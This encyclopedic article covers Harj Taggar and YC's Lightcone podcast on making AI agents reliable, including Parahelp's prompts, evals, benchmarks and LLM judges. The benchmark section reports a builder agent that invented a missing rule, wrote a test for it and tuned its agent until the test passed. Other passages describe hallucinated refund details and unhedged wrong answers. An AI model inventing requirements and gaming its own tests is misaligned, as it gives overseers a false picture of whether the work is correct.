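# Harj Taggar and the Lightcone podcast on building reliable AI agents

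## Harj Taggar, the Lightcone podcast and the terms it uses

Harj Taggar is a managing partner at Y Combinator (YC), a Californian firm that invests in very young startups and advises their founders in groups called batches. He is also one of the four regular hosts of YC's podcast, Lightcone. Since late 2024 the show has repeatedly discussed AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over several steps, such as settling a customer's complaint or fixing a bug in code. A founder can build an impressive demonstration of an agent in days, but it takes far longer to make one that handles thousands of real cases without inventing facts or refunding the wrong person. Taggar and his co-hosts have discussed at length how startups make agents that reliable.

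Taggar studied law at Oxford and first came to YC as a founder in the winter 2007 batch. His company, Auctomatic, made auction software for small businesses, and Live Current Media bought it in 2008. He became a YC partner in 2010. In *Welcome Aaron and Harj*, written while he was YC's president, Geoff Ralston describes Taggar as the first partner from outside the founding group, whose job was to help YC grow beyond 25 companies a batch. Taggar left in 2014 to start Triplebyte, which tested software engineers' technical skills for employers including Apple and American Express. Triplebyte raised more than $50 million over three funding rounds. Taggar was its chief executive until the end of 2019 and rejoined YC in 2020. Y Combinator's *Harj Taggar* profile credits him with advising more than 1,000 companies, five of which have gone public. Triplebyte used tests to judge whether people could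 do a job, and much of the talk about agents on Lightcone concerns how to judge the same thing about software.

### The show and its hosts

The other hosts are Garry Tan, YC's chief executive and an early employee of the data company Palantir; Jared Friedman, a managing partner who also works with YC's in-house software team; and Diana Hu, who co-founded the augmented-reality company Escher Reality. Y Combinator promoted Hu to managing partner in June 2026. Some episodes are conversations among the four, and in others they interview a founder or an engineer. Y Combinator's *Lightcone Podcast* listing and the firm's later programme notes give these dates for the main episodes on agents:

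- 4 October 2024: Jake Heller, co-founder of the legal software company Casetext, on vertical agents, meaning agents for one kind of work in one industry.
- 22 November 2024: the hosts on vertical agents as a rival to ordinary business software.
- 30 May 2025: *State-Of-The-Art Prompting For AI Agents*, the hosts' fullest treatment of how to instruct and test an agent.
- 30 October 2025: the hosts' reply to an MIT report, famous for the claim that 95% of corporate AI projects fail.
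- 6 February 2026: *We're All Addicted To Claude Code*, on Anthropic's coding agent, with the entrepreneur Calvin French-Owen as Y Combinator's guest.
- 17 February 2026: Boris Cherny, whom Y Combinator introduces as the creator of Claude Code.
- 21 February 2026: *The AI Agent Economy Is Here*, on the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw and on agents that pick software for their users.
- 27 May 2026: Pete Koomen on YC's own internal agents, in Y Combinator's *How To Build Superintelligence Inside Your Company* (2026).
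- 30 October 2026: Paul Copplestone of the database company Supabase, where agents account for roughly 70% of new activity.
- 16 November 2026: Lauren Tan and Roman Ugarte, who, by Y Combinator's account, helped take the agent product Grok Bot from first line of code to launch in seven weeks.

### What the hosts know, and what they own

Lightcone offers practitioners' testimony, most of it second-hand, with the partners passing on what founders tell them they have tried. In InfoCaptor's *State-Of-The-Art Prompting For AI Agents*, a transcript of the May 2025 episode, the hosts say that they surveyed "more than a dozen companies". Lightcone Podcast's *State-Of-The-Art Prompting For AI Agents* (2025), the show's own description of the episode, refers to lessons from hundreds of founders. Both figures can be right, since the first is the number of companies surveyed and the second includes founders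 the partners know more generally. The hosts do not explain how they chose the companies or what they asked them, and they give no count of how often the companies' agents failed.

Even so, their access is unusual. They persuaded Parahelp, a startup that sells a customer support agent, to let them show the instructions its agent uses on screen, which such companies seldom allow. They also build agents inside YC and talk about what went wrong. The show is therefore good evidence that a technique exists and that a company with paying customers relies on it. It is much weaker evidence of how much the technique helps, because nobody on the show compares an agent that uses the technique with the same agent without it.

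YC takes stakes in the startups it funds, so it also gains financially when they do well, and Y Combinator (2026) lists 954 AI startups in the directory of companies it has backed. Most of the companies the hosts praise come from this portfolio. Parahelp was in the summer 2024 batch. HappyRobot, which makes voice agents for freight companies, receives praise in the May 2025 episode for seven-figure contracts with the three largest logistics brokers in the world, and YC's announcement of Hu's promotion a year later names it among the breakout companies Hu has worked with. Taggar also praises a company he works with. In Y Combinator's *The AI Agent Economy Is Here* (2026), he describes Mintlify, which makes software documentation tools, as "doing fantastically", just after a co-host mentions Taggar's work with the company.

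YC's stake does not make the technical advice wrong, since its next batch of founders will act on that advice and bad advice would cost YC money too. The stake matters more for the choice of examples, because a partner has little reason to discuss a portfolio company's embarrassing failure on a public show. It also affects how the hosts measure success. They often cite contracts, but a large contract shows that a buyer expected an agent to work, not how often the agent makes errors.

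### Who said what

Remarks in the May 2025 transcript are hard to attribute to Taggar because it gives times but no speaker names and runs one person's words into the next. He is addressed by name only once in the half-hour, at about 27 minutes, when a co-host asks "Harj" what the two of them have learned from using scoring rubrics, written criteria that a model uses to score something. The answer, about how two models applied the same rubric differently, can safely be attributed to him.

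The episode's best-known line is probably Friedman's. About 14 minutes in, a speaker calls evals, the tests that a company runs on its agent, "the true crown jewel" of AI companies' data. The speaker is replying to Tan by name, so it can't be Tan. The same speaker goes on to report what Parahelp's founders "told me" about their prompts, and Friedman was the host who had obtained Parahelp's prompt. When a co-host asked "Jared" at the start of the episode for an example from one of his startups, the answer was Parahelp. This attribution is a fairly strong inference from context, and nothing in the episode connects the line with Taggar. Several other passages, including a long one on how the support startup Giga ML won its customers, have no identifiable speaker and are best credited to the hosts as a group.

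Speakers are easier to identify in the February 2026 episode. Its transcript labels the four speakers A to D, and the way they address one another shows who they are. Speaker C answers when a co-host brings up Mintlify and turns to Harj (which the transcription software spelled "Harsh"), and elsewhere refers to a point Jared made, so C is Taggar. Taggar says that a year earlier the coding products under discussion amounted to advanced autocomplete, whereas users of Claude Code now "just trust the agents to make decisions for them" and no longer supervise each move. If he is right, an agent's mistakes have become more serious, because fewer people are watching when it makes them.

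### One support ticket

An invented example helps explain the terms. A customer writes to a software company to say that it charged her card twice in May, and she asks for a refund of one payment.

Her message reaches a large language model (LLM), a model that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce text one small piece at a time. The LLM works from a prompt, which AI Engineer (2025) defines as a message supplied to a generative AI. Here the prompt contains the company's refund policy, its standing instructions to the model and the customer's complaint.

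The LLM cannot search a payment system by itself, so it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for an outside function, along with the values the function needs. Here it requests the May payments for the customer's account. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the search, finds two charges of $30 on the same day and adds them to the prompt. The LLM then writes a second tool call to refund $30. After the payment system confirms the refund, the LLM writes a reply to the customer.

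An LLM that takes actions through tools in this way, over several steps, is an agent. People use the word loosely. In *112 items tagged “prompt-engineering”*, the programmer Simon Willison complained in 2024 that most of them assume everyone else shares their definition, and he praised Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic for stating theirs. Schluntz and Zhang call a system an "agent" only if the model directs the process, and a "workflow" if a programmer set the path in advance. By their definitions, a program that always searches for the payment and then has a model draft a letter is a workflow. The system in the example is an agent because the model's output determines whether the next step is a search, a refund, a question to the customer or a transfer to a human colleague. Lightcone's hosts don't give their own definition in the May 2025 episode.

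Suppose the payment search fails and returns nothing, but the instructions still require the reply to state the amount and date of the refund. The LLM may well write that the company returned $30 on 14 May. This is a hallucination, meaning output that presents as fact something that is false or has no basis in the information available. One of the hosts gives much the same explanation in the May 2025 episode. If a developer demands output in a particular format and the model lacks the information to fill it, the model tends to fill it anyway. In an agent, a hallucination can also lead to harmful actions. For example, an invented account number in a tool call may send money to a stranger.

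The company can guard against a repeat by turning the ticket into an eval, a test case with a defined way to judge the result. Its engineers save the complaint with a copy of the payment records, run the agent on them, and check that it issues exactly one refund, of $30, to the right account. A second version of the case includes the broken search, and the agent passes only if it refunds nothing and asks for help. Code can check both results, but judging whether the reply is clear and courteous is harder and needs a person, or a second model with a rubric. The engineers rerun all the evals whenever they change the prompt or switch to a newer model. Willison (2025), in *3rd July 2025*, relays a comparison from Hamel Husain, who teaches a course on evals, that evaluation belongs in developing an AI product much as debugging belongs in writing software.

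### Why many steps are harder than one

Even this small ticket has about ten steps. The agent must read the complaint, identify the account, find the payments, compare them, consult the policy, choose an action, issue the refund, confirm that it went through, write the reply and close the ticket. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. For ten steps at 95%, that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about four tickets in ten go wrong even though each step looks dependable. At 99% per step, about 90% of ten-step tickets come out right, but a fifty-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time.

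The calculation is an illustration that none of the hosts makes, but it fits what one of them said in May 2025, that the last 5 to 10% of correctness is the hard part of building these products. A 5% error rate might be tolerable in a one-step task.

The assumption that steps fail independently is weak. Real failures tend to cluster, because a single confusing complaint can spoil several steps at once. If each of ten steps succeeds on 95% of tickets, the agent completes 95% of them when the same 5% fail at every step, but only 50% when each step fails on a different 5%. The success rate for the whole task can be anywhere in that range, so a company has to test its agent on complete tickets to measure it.

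Error recovery changes the calculation more than anything else. Suppose the agent notices some of its failed steps and retries each one once, with the same 95% chance of success.

| Share of failed steps that the agent notices | Success per step after one retry | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Half | 97.4% | 77% |
| Four in five | 98.8% | 89% |
| All | 99.75% | 98% |

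An agent that catches four in five of its own mistakes does nearly as well over ten steps as one that gets 99% of steps right the first time. But retrying helps only if the second attempt has a real chance of succeeding and the first did no lasting harm. An agent that is still missing the same piece of information has little chance on the second attempt. If a refund went through and only the confirmation was lost, a retry pays the customer twice.

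Coding agents meet both conditions unusually well, because faulty code often stops with an error message and a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. Y Combinator's notes for a November 2026 interview with Amjad Masad, head of the programming company Replit, describe an agent from 2024 that kept working through errors until the software ran. A support agent that misreads a refund policy gets no error message, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the customer complains again.

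## Parahelp's customer support agent: its published prompt and private tests

Parahelp tries to catch its support agent's mistakes before the customer does by having a second model check each action before it takes effect. Anker Ryhl and Mads Liechti, who had built apps together since high school, founded the company to handle support tickets for software firms. In May 2025 the Lightcone hosts named Perplexity, Replit and Bolt among its customers. Y Combinator's page on Parahelp describes an agent that resolves tickets "end-to-end", for example by looking up a subscription and processing a refund itself. Parahelp judges the agent by the share of tickets it resolves this way, and the company's income depends on the number resolved. Drag (2026), a rival supplier, reports that Parahelp was charging $1 per resolved ticket in November 2026. Buyers can easily understand this measure, but its accuracy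 depends on how "resolved" is defined, since a customer who stops writing after a wrong answer could be counted as a success.

### The manager and the planner

Parahelp released two prompts, one for a model that plans the agent's actions and one for a model that checks them. The hosts scrolled through about six pages on screen and discussed them as a single prompt.

In the checking prompt, the model acts as the manager of a customer service agent and decides whether to accept or reject one tool call. Following numbered steps, it reads the ticket and the agent's messages so far, then compares the call with the customer service policy and a checklist. The model accepts the call if it passes both and otherwise rejects it with a comment explaining why. The comment may also point out an earlier omission, such as information that the agent should have looked up first.

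Suppose the agent handling the double-charge ticket asks to refund $30 before it has searched for the payments. The manager model rejects the call with a comment that the agent must find both charges first. The agent then runs the search and requests the refund again. This check adds a model call for every action, and it fails if both models misread the policy in the same way.

The manager model must put its verdict between XML-style tags, which are labels in angle brackets that mark where a piece of text starts and ends. Ordinary software can then find the verdict and either run the tool or return the comment. Diana Hu, who walked through the prompt on the show, said the tags also help because many models were trained on XML-like text and follow it more easily. She offered no comparison to support this.

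The prompt also seems to contain a mistake. Parahelp first asks for rejections in a `manager_feedback` tag, then three times asks for them in a `manager_verify` tag. Software that checks only for the second tag would miss a rejection written in the first. Parahelp's code may accept both, but the prompt alone doesn't show whether it does.

The planning prompt covers what the agent should do next. Each step of a plan names a tool and describes why and how to use it. Steps can sit inside "if" blocks, and because there is no "else", the model must write a condition for every branch. It plans before it knows what a search will find, so it refers to the result by a placeholder name, and Parahelp forbids it to guess the result. In Parahelp's sample plan, the agent searches the help centre for a particular error and replies if it finds instructions. If it finds none, it searches for general troubleshooting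 advice, and if that fails too, it asks the customer for one more specific detail. Hu said this looks more like programming than English.

There is some evidence that describing a role changes what a model does. Willison (2026) relays Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5.2 often consolidated duplicated code when told that a code base was its own, but tended to add to the existing structure when the prompt presented the code as someone else's. This change in working style on small coding tasks doesn't establish that a model called a manager catches more bad refunds than one given the same checklist without the title.

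### One prompt for many customers

Much of the checking prompt consists of blanks that Parahelp's software fills with a particular customer's policy and checklist, the available tools and the agent's own instructions. Parahelp can therefore use the same prompt for both Perplexity and Bolt. It also revealed less than the six pages suggest, because the policy and checklist, which decide most verdicts, stayed private.

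In InfoCaptor's transcript, one of the hosts describes three layers of prompt. The system prompt sets out how the company's product works for everyone. The developer prompt adds details specific to one customer, such as how Perplexity wants certain questions handled. The user prompt is what an end user types, such as a request to Replit for a website with particular buttons. The host thinks Parahelp has no user prompt, because end users don't operate its product directly. Their complaints still reach the model, so Parahelp doesn't control all of the agent's input.

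Jared Friedman said the layers matter commercially because every customer has slightly different workflows, and a startup that writes a new prompt for each one turns into a consulting company. He borrowed the programming terms "forking", which here means copying a prompt and altering the copy for one customer, and "merging", which means bringing improvements back into the shared version. If 40 customers have forked prompts, an engineer who finds a better way to check refunds has to make the change 40 times. A shared layer reduces that to one change, but it reaches all 40 customers, including any whose policy it breaks.

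Customer-specific examples belong in the second layer. One host was surprised that Parahelp's published prompt included no real scenario paired with its correct output. Another replied that those examples come at the next stage, because each company wants its tickets answered in its own way. The hosts consider worked examples among the most dependable ways to improve a model's output. They cite Jazzberry, a startup that finds bugs automatically and puts examples of very hard ones into its prompts.

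One such bug is the N+1 query. If a web page lists 100 orders with each buyer's name, careless code queries the database once for the list and then once for each name, making 101 requests where one or two would do. The page displays correctly, so ordinary tests pass, and the bug only becomes obvious when the site slows down. A written definition of the bug has to cover many forms of code, while an example shows the model the pattern. The host who described Jazzberry compared this to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. The comparison is loose, because an example in a prompt helps the model and a test checks it. If a company uses the same case for both, passing the test shows only that the model can repeat an answer it has already seen.

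### The case for evals as the main asset

Early in the episode, Friedman calls prompts the crown jewels of companies like Parahelp, but Parahelp's founders use that phrase for their evals. They argue that without the evals, nobody knows why the prompt is written as it is, and improving it is very hard. They had just given the prompt away, so they had some reason to play down its value. But the two spellings of the rejection tag suggest that their argument is sound. An engineer with Parahelp's tests could delete one spelling and see whether anything broke.

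A co-host, probably Garry Tan, then said that to write good evals, a founder has to sit beside someone like a regional tractor sales manager in Nebraska, learn what that person cares about, and turn it into specific cases. The host's example was deciding whether to honour a tractor's warranty when an invoice arrives.

Here is how that might work, with invented figures. The written warranty covers 24 months from delivery and excludes parts that wear out, such as belts. While watching the manager work, the founder sees her pay for a gearbox that failed in month 25, because the dealer had noted the same grinding noise in month 23. No document contains that rule. The founder saves six claims as evals and tries three versions of the prompt:

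| Claim | Right decision | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pump fails in month 10 | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| 2. Pump fails in month 30 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3. Gearbox fails in month 25; dealer noted the noise in month 23 | Pay | Refuse (wrong) | Pay | Pay |
| 4. Belt wears out in month 8 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5. Gearbox fails in month 26; dealer fixed a cab light in month 22 | Refuse | Refuse | Pay (wrong) | Refuse |
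| 6. Engine fails; invoice has no delivery date | Ask for the date | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Score | | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Prompt A contains only the written warranty. Prompt B adds an instruction to pay if the dealer recorded a problem before the warranty ended. This fixes claim 3 but breaks claim 5, where the agent now pays for a gearbox because the dealer had recorded a problem with a cab light. An engineer who retested only claim 3 would miss the new failure. The total number of passes is unchanged, so checking only that would suggest the edit had no effect. Prompt C requires the dealer to have recorded *the same* problem, and every case passes. If a colleague later cuts "the same" to shorten the prompt, claim 5 will fail again, and the team will see why those words were there.

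A set as small as these six cases can still be useful. Becker's (2026) workshop for Anthropic, *Eval-driven agent development*, has developers write ten cases and block any release that breaks one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. It also says that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on each case. Claim 3 might not meet this standard, because a manager in another region could well refuse it. The company would then have to settle its policy before it could blame the agent.

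### Casetext's thousands of tests

Jake Heller had made much the same case on Lightcone in October 2024, in an episode that Taggar missed. His company, Casetext, got early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and moved all of its roughly 120 staff to work on an AI legal assistant called CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters later bought the company for $650 million. In Ochtarcus' *Why Vertical LLM Agents Are The New $1 Billion SaaS Opportunities*, a transcript of the episode, Heller explains that his team began by asking how the best attorney in the world would do each job. For legal research, that attorney would turn a question into a dozen or so database searches, read every result, take notes and write a memo. Casetext wrote a separate prompt for each of these steps and used between one and two dozen prompts in all.

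The team wrote tests for every prompt, first a few dozen, then hundreds and eventually thousands. For the step that produces searches, they wrote out what good searches would look like for each sample question. Heller had never much believed in test-driven development for ordinary code, but working with prompts changed his mind, because an instruction that solved one problem could easily break something else, as Prompt B does with the tractors.

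Some tests were worth keeping even while every model failed them. Casetext took a lawyer's real brief of about 40 pages, slightly altered its quotations from a case, and asked models what the lawyer had got wrong. Earlier models found nothing, but OpenAI's o1 detected the changes, so Casetext knew within days of o1's release that the model could do something new for lawyers.

Heller overstated his case when he said that a prompt that passes even a hundred tests will very probably handle the next hundred thousand inputs with complete accuracy. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing a hundred random tests (0.99¹⁰⁰), yet it would make about a thousand mistakes in a hundred thousand uses. With 95% confidence, a perfect score on a hundred tests rules out only failure rates above about 3%. This limit assumes that the tests resemble real use and that nobody tuned the prompt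 on them, but Heller's team revised its prompts until the tests passed.

### What support-agent benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks apply the same idea to support agents in general. In tau-bench, one model plays a customer with an identity and a goal, such as changing a flight. The agent talks to this customer and calls tools, and it has to follow the airline's or shop's policy. Software then compares the final database with the correct one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers this design well suited to studying reliability because the agents fail in realistic ways, by giving wrong information, breaking policy or leaving a transaction unfinished.

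Tau-bench also introduced a stricter score, the share of tasks that an agent completes on every one of several attempts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the original result for GPT-4o, which completed 61% of retail tasks on one attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have completed only about 2% of them eight times in a row. It was therefore dependable on some tasks and poor on others, and a company could in principle identify which kinds of ticket to trust it with. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the tests to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing the score for repeated attempts by the score for a single attempt. GPT-4o would score 0.41 on this measure, where 1 is perfect.

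Much newer models can be inconsistent too. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at multi-stage data analysis, which is different work from customer support. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% but all three times on only 31%. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent on another group, scoring the same on both measures.

The most informative test of Parahelp's claims is *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Princeton and at Sierra, which also sells support agents. The researchers gave AI coding agents a business's handbooks, transcripts and spreadsheets, had them build a support agent, and tested the result on simulated customers. The best builder, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of conversations. Even agents built by an expert who knew the correct policies passed only 82.2%. Both sets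 of agents had to stay within a budget for each conversation, so a company willing to pay more might do better.

In some of these tasks, only a simulated client knew part of the policy, much like the sales manager's rule about gearboxes. Agents averaged 0.16 when their builders asked the client nothing and 0.50 when the builders asked at least four questions, though some of that difference may come from other things careful builders do well. One builder searched the records three times for a missing figure and gave up, when asking the client once would have produced it. Another invented a missing rule, wrote a test for it and adjusted its agent until the test passed. The best argument for the trip to Nebraska is that evals based on a developer's misunderstanding can't reveal it.

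Shi and colleagues also offer some support for Parahelp's manager. A one-line hint to sort requests by intent and review tool calls raised a builder's score in the telecom tasks from 31% to 67%. The hint combined two ideas and the researchers tried it in one domain, so it is unclear how much the review contributed.

Benchmarks can have bugs too. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that did nothing scored 38% on tau-bench's airline tasks, because the right response was often to refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that refused every tractor claim would likewise score three out of six. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, found that tau-bench still contained unsolvable tasks after revisions and that its method of combining scores made some models look better than they were. Benchmarks can also score an agent too low.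 Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the policy that left the customer better off.

### The dispute over evals

Some practitioners think enthusiasm for evals has gone too far. The bluntest criticism is *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't*, by a founder of AgentOps, which raised money to sell evals. The essay argues that most AI products need logging, quality checks and good taste, and that vendors sell generic scores for qualities like "relevancy" that tell a company little about its own product. It also imagines an AI video-editing company that recruits experienced editors to rank its product's work, but the editors disagree about what quality means. The essay's criticism is aimed at evals bought from outsiders, however. It quotes the author's friend at an AI voice company, who considers evals too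 central to the product to outsource, which is close to what Parahelp told Friedman.

Hamel Husain and his fellow teacher Shreya Shankar accept part of this criticism. In *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (2026), they warn against ready-made metrics and against automating tests before anyone has read the data. Husain's *Case Study* (2026) describes a Brazilian education charity that wrote its scoring criteria before it studied its lesson planner's failures. The planner never failed most of the criteria, so the team had labelled data unnecessarily. The team also built an eval for a fault that needed only a simple fix. Husain still regards error analysis and evaluation as central, and in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he says they take up 60–80% of development time on his projects.

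A second dispute is about whether to test before release or monitor afterwards. Li and Goyal (2025), in *A/B testing can't keep up with AI*, argued that comparing versions on live users is no longer enough and that "the future is evals". Goyal runs Braintrust, which sells eval software. Raindrop, which sells monitoring, replied in *Thoughts on Evals* that a set of evals becomes a list of problems a company already knows about, while users keep finding new ones. Raindrop would run about 100 cases to catch obvious breakage, release the change to a small share of users and watch for trouble. It admits it could not safely change its own product without evals.

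Raindrop has a point that evals can miss unknown problems. *The Return of the Eval* recounts a routing fault at Anthropic that at its worst degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The fault lasted for weeks because the company's evals did not measure what users were noticing. But monitoring finds a mistake only after it has reached someone. That may be acceptable for a clumsy sentence, which a company can correct the next day, but it is much less acceptable for a refund to the wrong account.

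The remaining disagreement is about when to start building evals. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers of coding agents to rely first on instinct and their own daily use, and to add evals in a second phase. Anthropic recommends starting early, though it built Claude Code on feedback from staff and users and added evals later. Bolt's team also began building evals only after its agent was in wide use. The case for early evals is much stronger for a product like Parahelp's, because programmers can judge a coding agent's work as they use it, while a founder who has never handled a tractor warranty lacks the instinct to judge a support agent's. In *Build Evals That Actually Matter*, Ung and Sharma (2026) of Lyft tie the decision to launch a support agent directly to its test results, because a careful prompt and good tools don't guarantee that the agent can handle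 a real conversation.

Parahelp has moved on from a fixed set of tests. Sacra's investment research note *Parahelp automates prompt engineering and analysis* describes a newer tool that reviews real tickets, rewrites the agent's instructions and tests the changes, work that customers' support teams used to do by hand. In May 2026 Ryhl gave a talk at an Anthropic conference, *You should build evaluation engineers instead of evaluation sets*, arguing that current methods fall short for agents that work for hours on complex tasks.

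## YC's investor-scoring system: rubrics, missing information and prompt revision

YC gave its own models a vaguer job than Parahelp's checking model, which only has to accept or reject a tool call. YC's models were meant to help founders decide whose money to take. In InfoCaptor's transcript of the May 2025 episode, a co-host explains that the system scored investors from 0 to 100, where 0 meant never taking the investor's money and 100 meant taking it right away. The co-host and Harj Taggar had worked on the rubrics together.

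Taggar said that anyone who wants a number from a model should give it a rubric, so that it has some basis for telling an 80 from a 90. But rubrics are never perfect, because there are always exceptions. YC had tried the same rubric on two leading models of the time, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 applied it strictly and heavily penalised anything that didn't fit. Gemini applied it but also reasoned about why an investor might deserve a higher or lower score than the rubric implied. Taggar likened o3 to a soldier and Gemini to a "high agency" employee.

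This comparison was informal, and both models are now well out of date. YC published no data from the comparison, and nobody on the show said which model's scores had helped founders more.

### What a rigid judge gains and loses

The co-host's example of a hard case was an investor with an excellent record who is overwhelmed, replies slowly and sometimes accidentally stops answering founders. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rubric gives up to 50 points for the investor's record, 30 for prompt replies and 20 for founders' references. This investor earns 48, 4 and 18, for a total of 70. A judge that applies the rubric rigidly would report 70, while a more flexible one might report 85 because founders who reached the investor found the help worth the wait.

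The rigid score is easier to check and correct. If 70 looks wrong, YC can find the rule responsible and change it, which also corrects the score of every similar investor. But someone has to foresee the exceptions and write them down. A flexible judge can handle unforeseen cases, but it may score two investors with identical records differently. It might also score a famous firm more leniently than an unknown one, because it has learned from a lot of text about the famous one. YC could test for this by swapping the names on two records and scoring them again.

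A score of 85 isn't necessarily better, either. A founder with six weeks of cash left needs an investor who replies, so even 70 may be too high for that founder.

### How far a score depends on the judge

Researchers call a model that scores something an LLM judge, and their results support Taggar's main observation. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models the correct answers to 600 difficult questions and had them decide whether other answers to those questions were correct. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average. But on the 47 most ambiguous items, two judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

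Their results loosely resemble the contrast between the soldier and the high-agency employee. On 124 items where nearly all the judges agreed, every mistake by the three OpenAI models was to reject a correct answer, and every mistake by Gemini 3.7 Flash was to accept a wrong one. The resemblance may be a coincidence, and Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured a familiar style, because another Gemini model had written the answers. A model's "personality" as a judge also depends partly on how detailed its prompt is. With a minimal prompt, 81% of the judges' mistakes were wrong acceptances, compared with 52% with long, detailed instructions.

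LLM judges can differ widely in harshness even when their scores correlate about equally well with human scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, gave 12 models the same rubric and 977 Brazilian student essays to score from 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest model's average score was 219 points below the most lenient model's. Correlation doesn't reveal this gap because it ignores whether one judge scores everything lower than another. A proportional gap on YC's scale would be 22 points, enough to separate an investor worth pursuing from one to avoid.

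Upgrading a model can have the same effect. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the average essay score fell by 133 points. Asking one judge several times and averaging the results made the scores steadier but no more accurate. Correcting each judge's scores by their average difference from human scores on 100 essays helped more, cutting the typical error from 191 points to 160. YC could do something similar by having partners score 20 or 30 investors, then running the judge on the same investors whenever the model or rubric changes.

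Small differences in score mean very little. One of the hosts suggested an investor might be "a 91 instead of like an 89", but judges often fail to reproduce their own scores that closely. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran seven judges twice on identical material at the lowest randomness setting. The two scores matched between 64% and 98% of the time, depending on the judge and the test, with the lowest rate on a ten-point scale.

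The researchers then reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, without changing the descriptions. Agreement fell further in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and test. On one set of summaries, Google's Gemma 4 31B repeated its own score 97.7% of the time but gave the equivalent score only 80.8% of the time after the reversal. Even a very consistent judge can therefore respond partly to the numerals rather than to their meanings in the rubric. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies related biases from the order of a rubric's levels and the labels on its scores.

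The 0–100 scale is a reasonable choice. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between models and people in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, using a statistic where 1 is perfect. They found 0.85 for a 0–5 scale, 0.84 for 0–100 and 0.81 for 0–10. The subject matter made a bigger difference. When rating the quality of summaries, a panel of humans reached a reliability of 0.93 and a panel of models only 0.57. Judging investors is probably more like judging summaries than like checking facts, so it makes sense for a founder to treat an 89 and a 91 as the same score.

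### Two ways to report missing information

A judge also needs the facts required to apply its rubric. The hosts described two kinds of escape hatch, which let a model report that facts are missing instead of inventing them.

Tropir, a YC startup that helps companies debug their prompts, instructs the model to "stop and ask me" rather than make something up when it doesn't have enough information to decide. Jared Friedman's version of this escape hatch, which YC uses internally, is an extra output field called "debug info", where the model can describe anything confusing or underspecified in what the developer gave it. YC's developers read the field after running the system on real data, and Friedman said it ends up as a to-do list for them.

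The hosts showed no output from either system. An invented result for the slow-replying investor might look like this:

```
{
  "score": 74,
  "reason": "Excellent record; slow to reply to founders.",
  "debug_info": "The rubric deducts points for slow replies
    in the past year. Two of the three founder notes have
    no date. Treated both as recent."
}
```

Under Tropir's instruction, the model would leave the score blank and return a question about when the two undated notes were written. If the surrounding software stops and sends that question to somebody, a person sees it before anyone uses the score. With Friedman's field, the founder may already have seen the 74 and turned the investor down by the time a developer reads the complaint. That delay is tolerable for a score that YC can correct next week. But if an agent records a failed payment search in the same field and issues a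 refund anyway, the developer reads the warning too late to stop the refund.

A company can use both methods, though, since a question resolves one case while a complaint can expose a fault that affects hundreds, such as a form with no place for founders to enter a date. When the debug field contains a complaint, ordinary code could hold back the action if it is hard to reverse, and otherwise log the complaint.

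Friedman's complaint field has a weakness too, because a model that invents an answer to fill a required field may also invent a complaint. The field should therefore be optional, and the company's evals should include some complete records for which the model should leave it empty.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because training and testing reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a model trained to score well learns to guess. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, and think that adding more tests for hallucination would not be enough.

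A startup can change its own evals, even though it can't change the main benchmarks. If an eval scores a request for help no better than a wrong answer, an agent with an escape hatch will look worse than one that guesses. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and a request for help scores 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If a wrong refund is three times as bad as a right one is good, the agent should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95%.

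Models don't reliably sound unsure when they are guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Some questions lacked a detail the model needed, such as which person or event was meant. Models attempted to answer such questions 471 times, but first stated an assumption or pointed out the gap only 27 times. Over half of the 471 answers were wrong.

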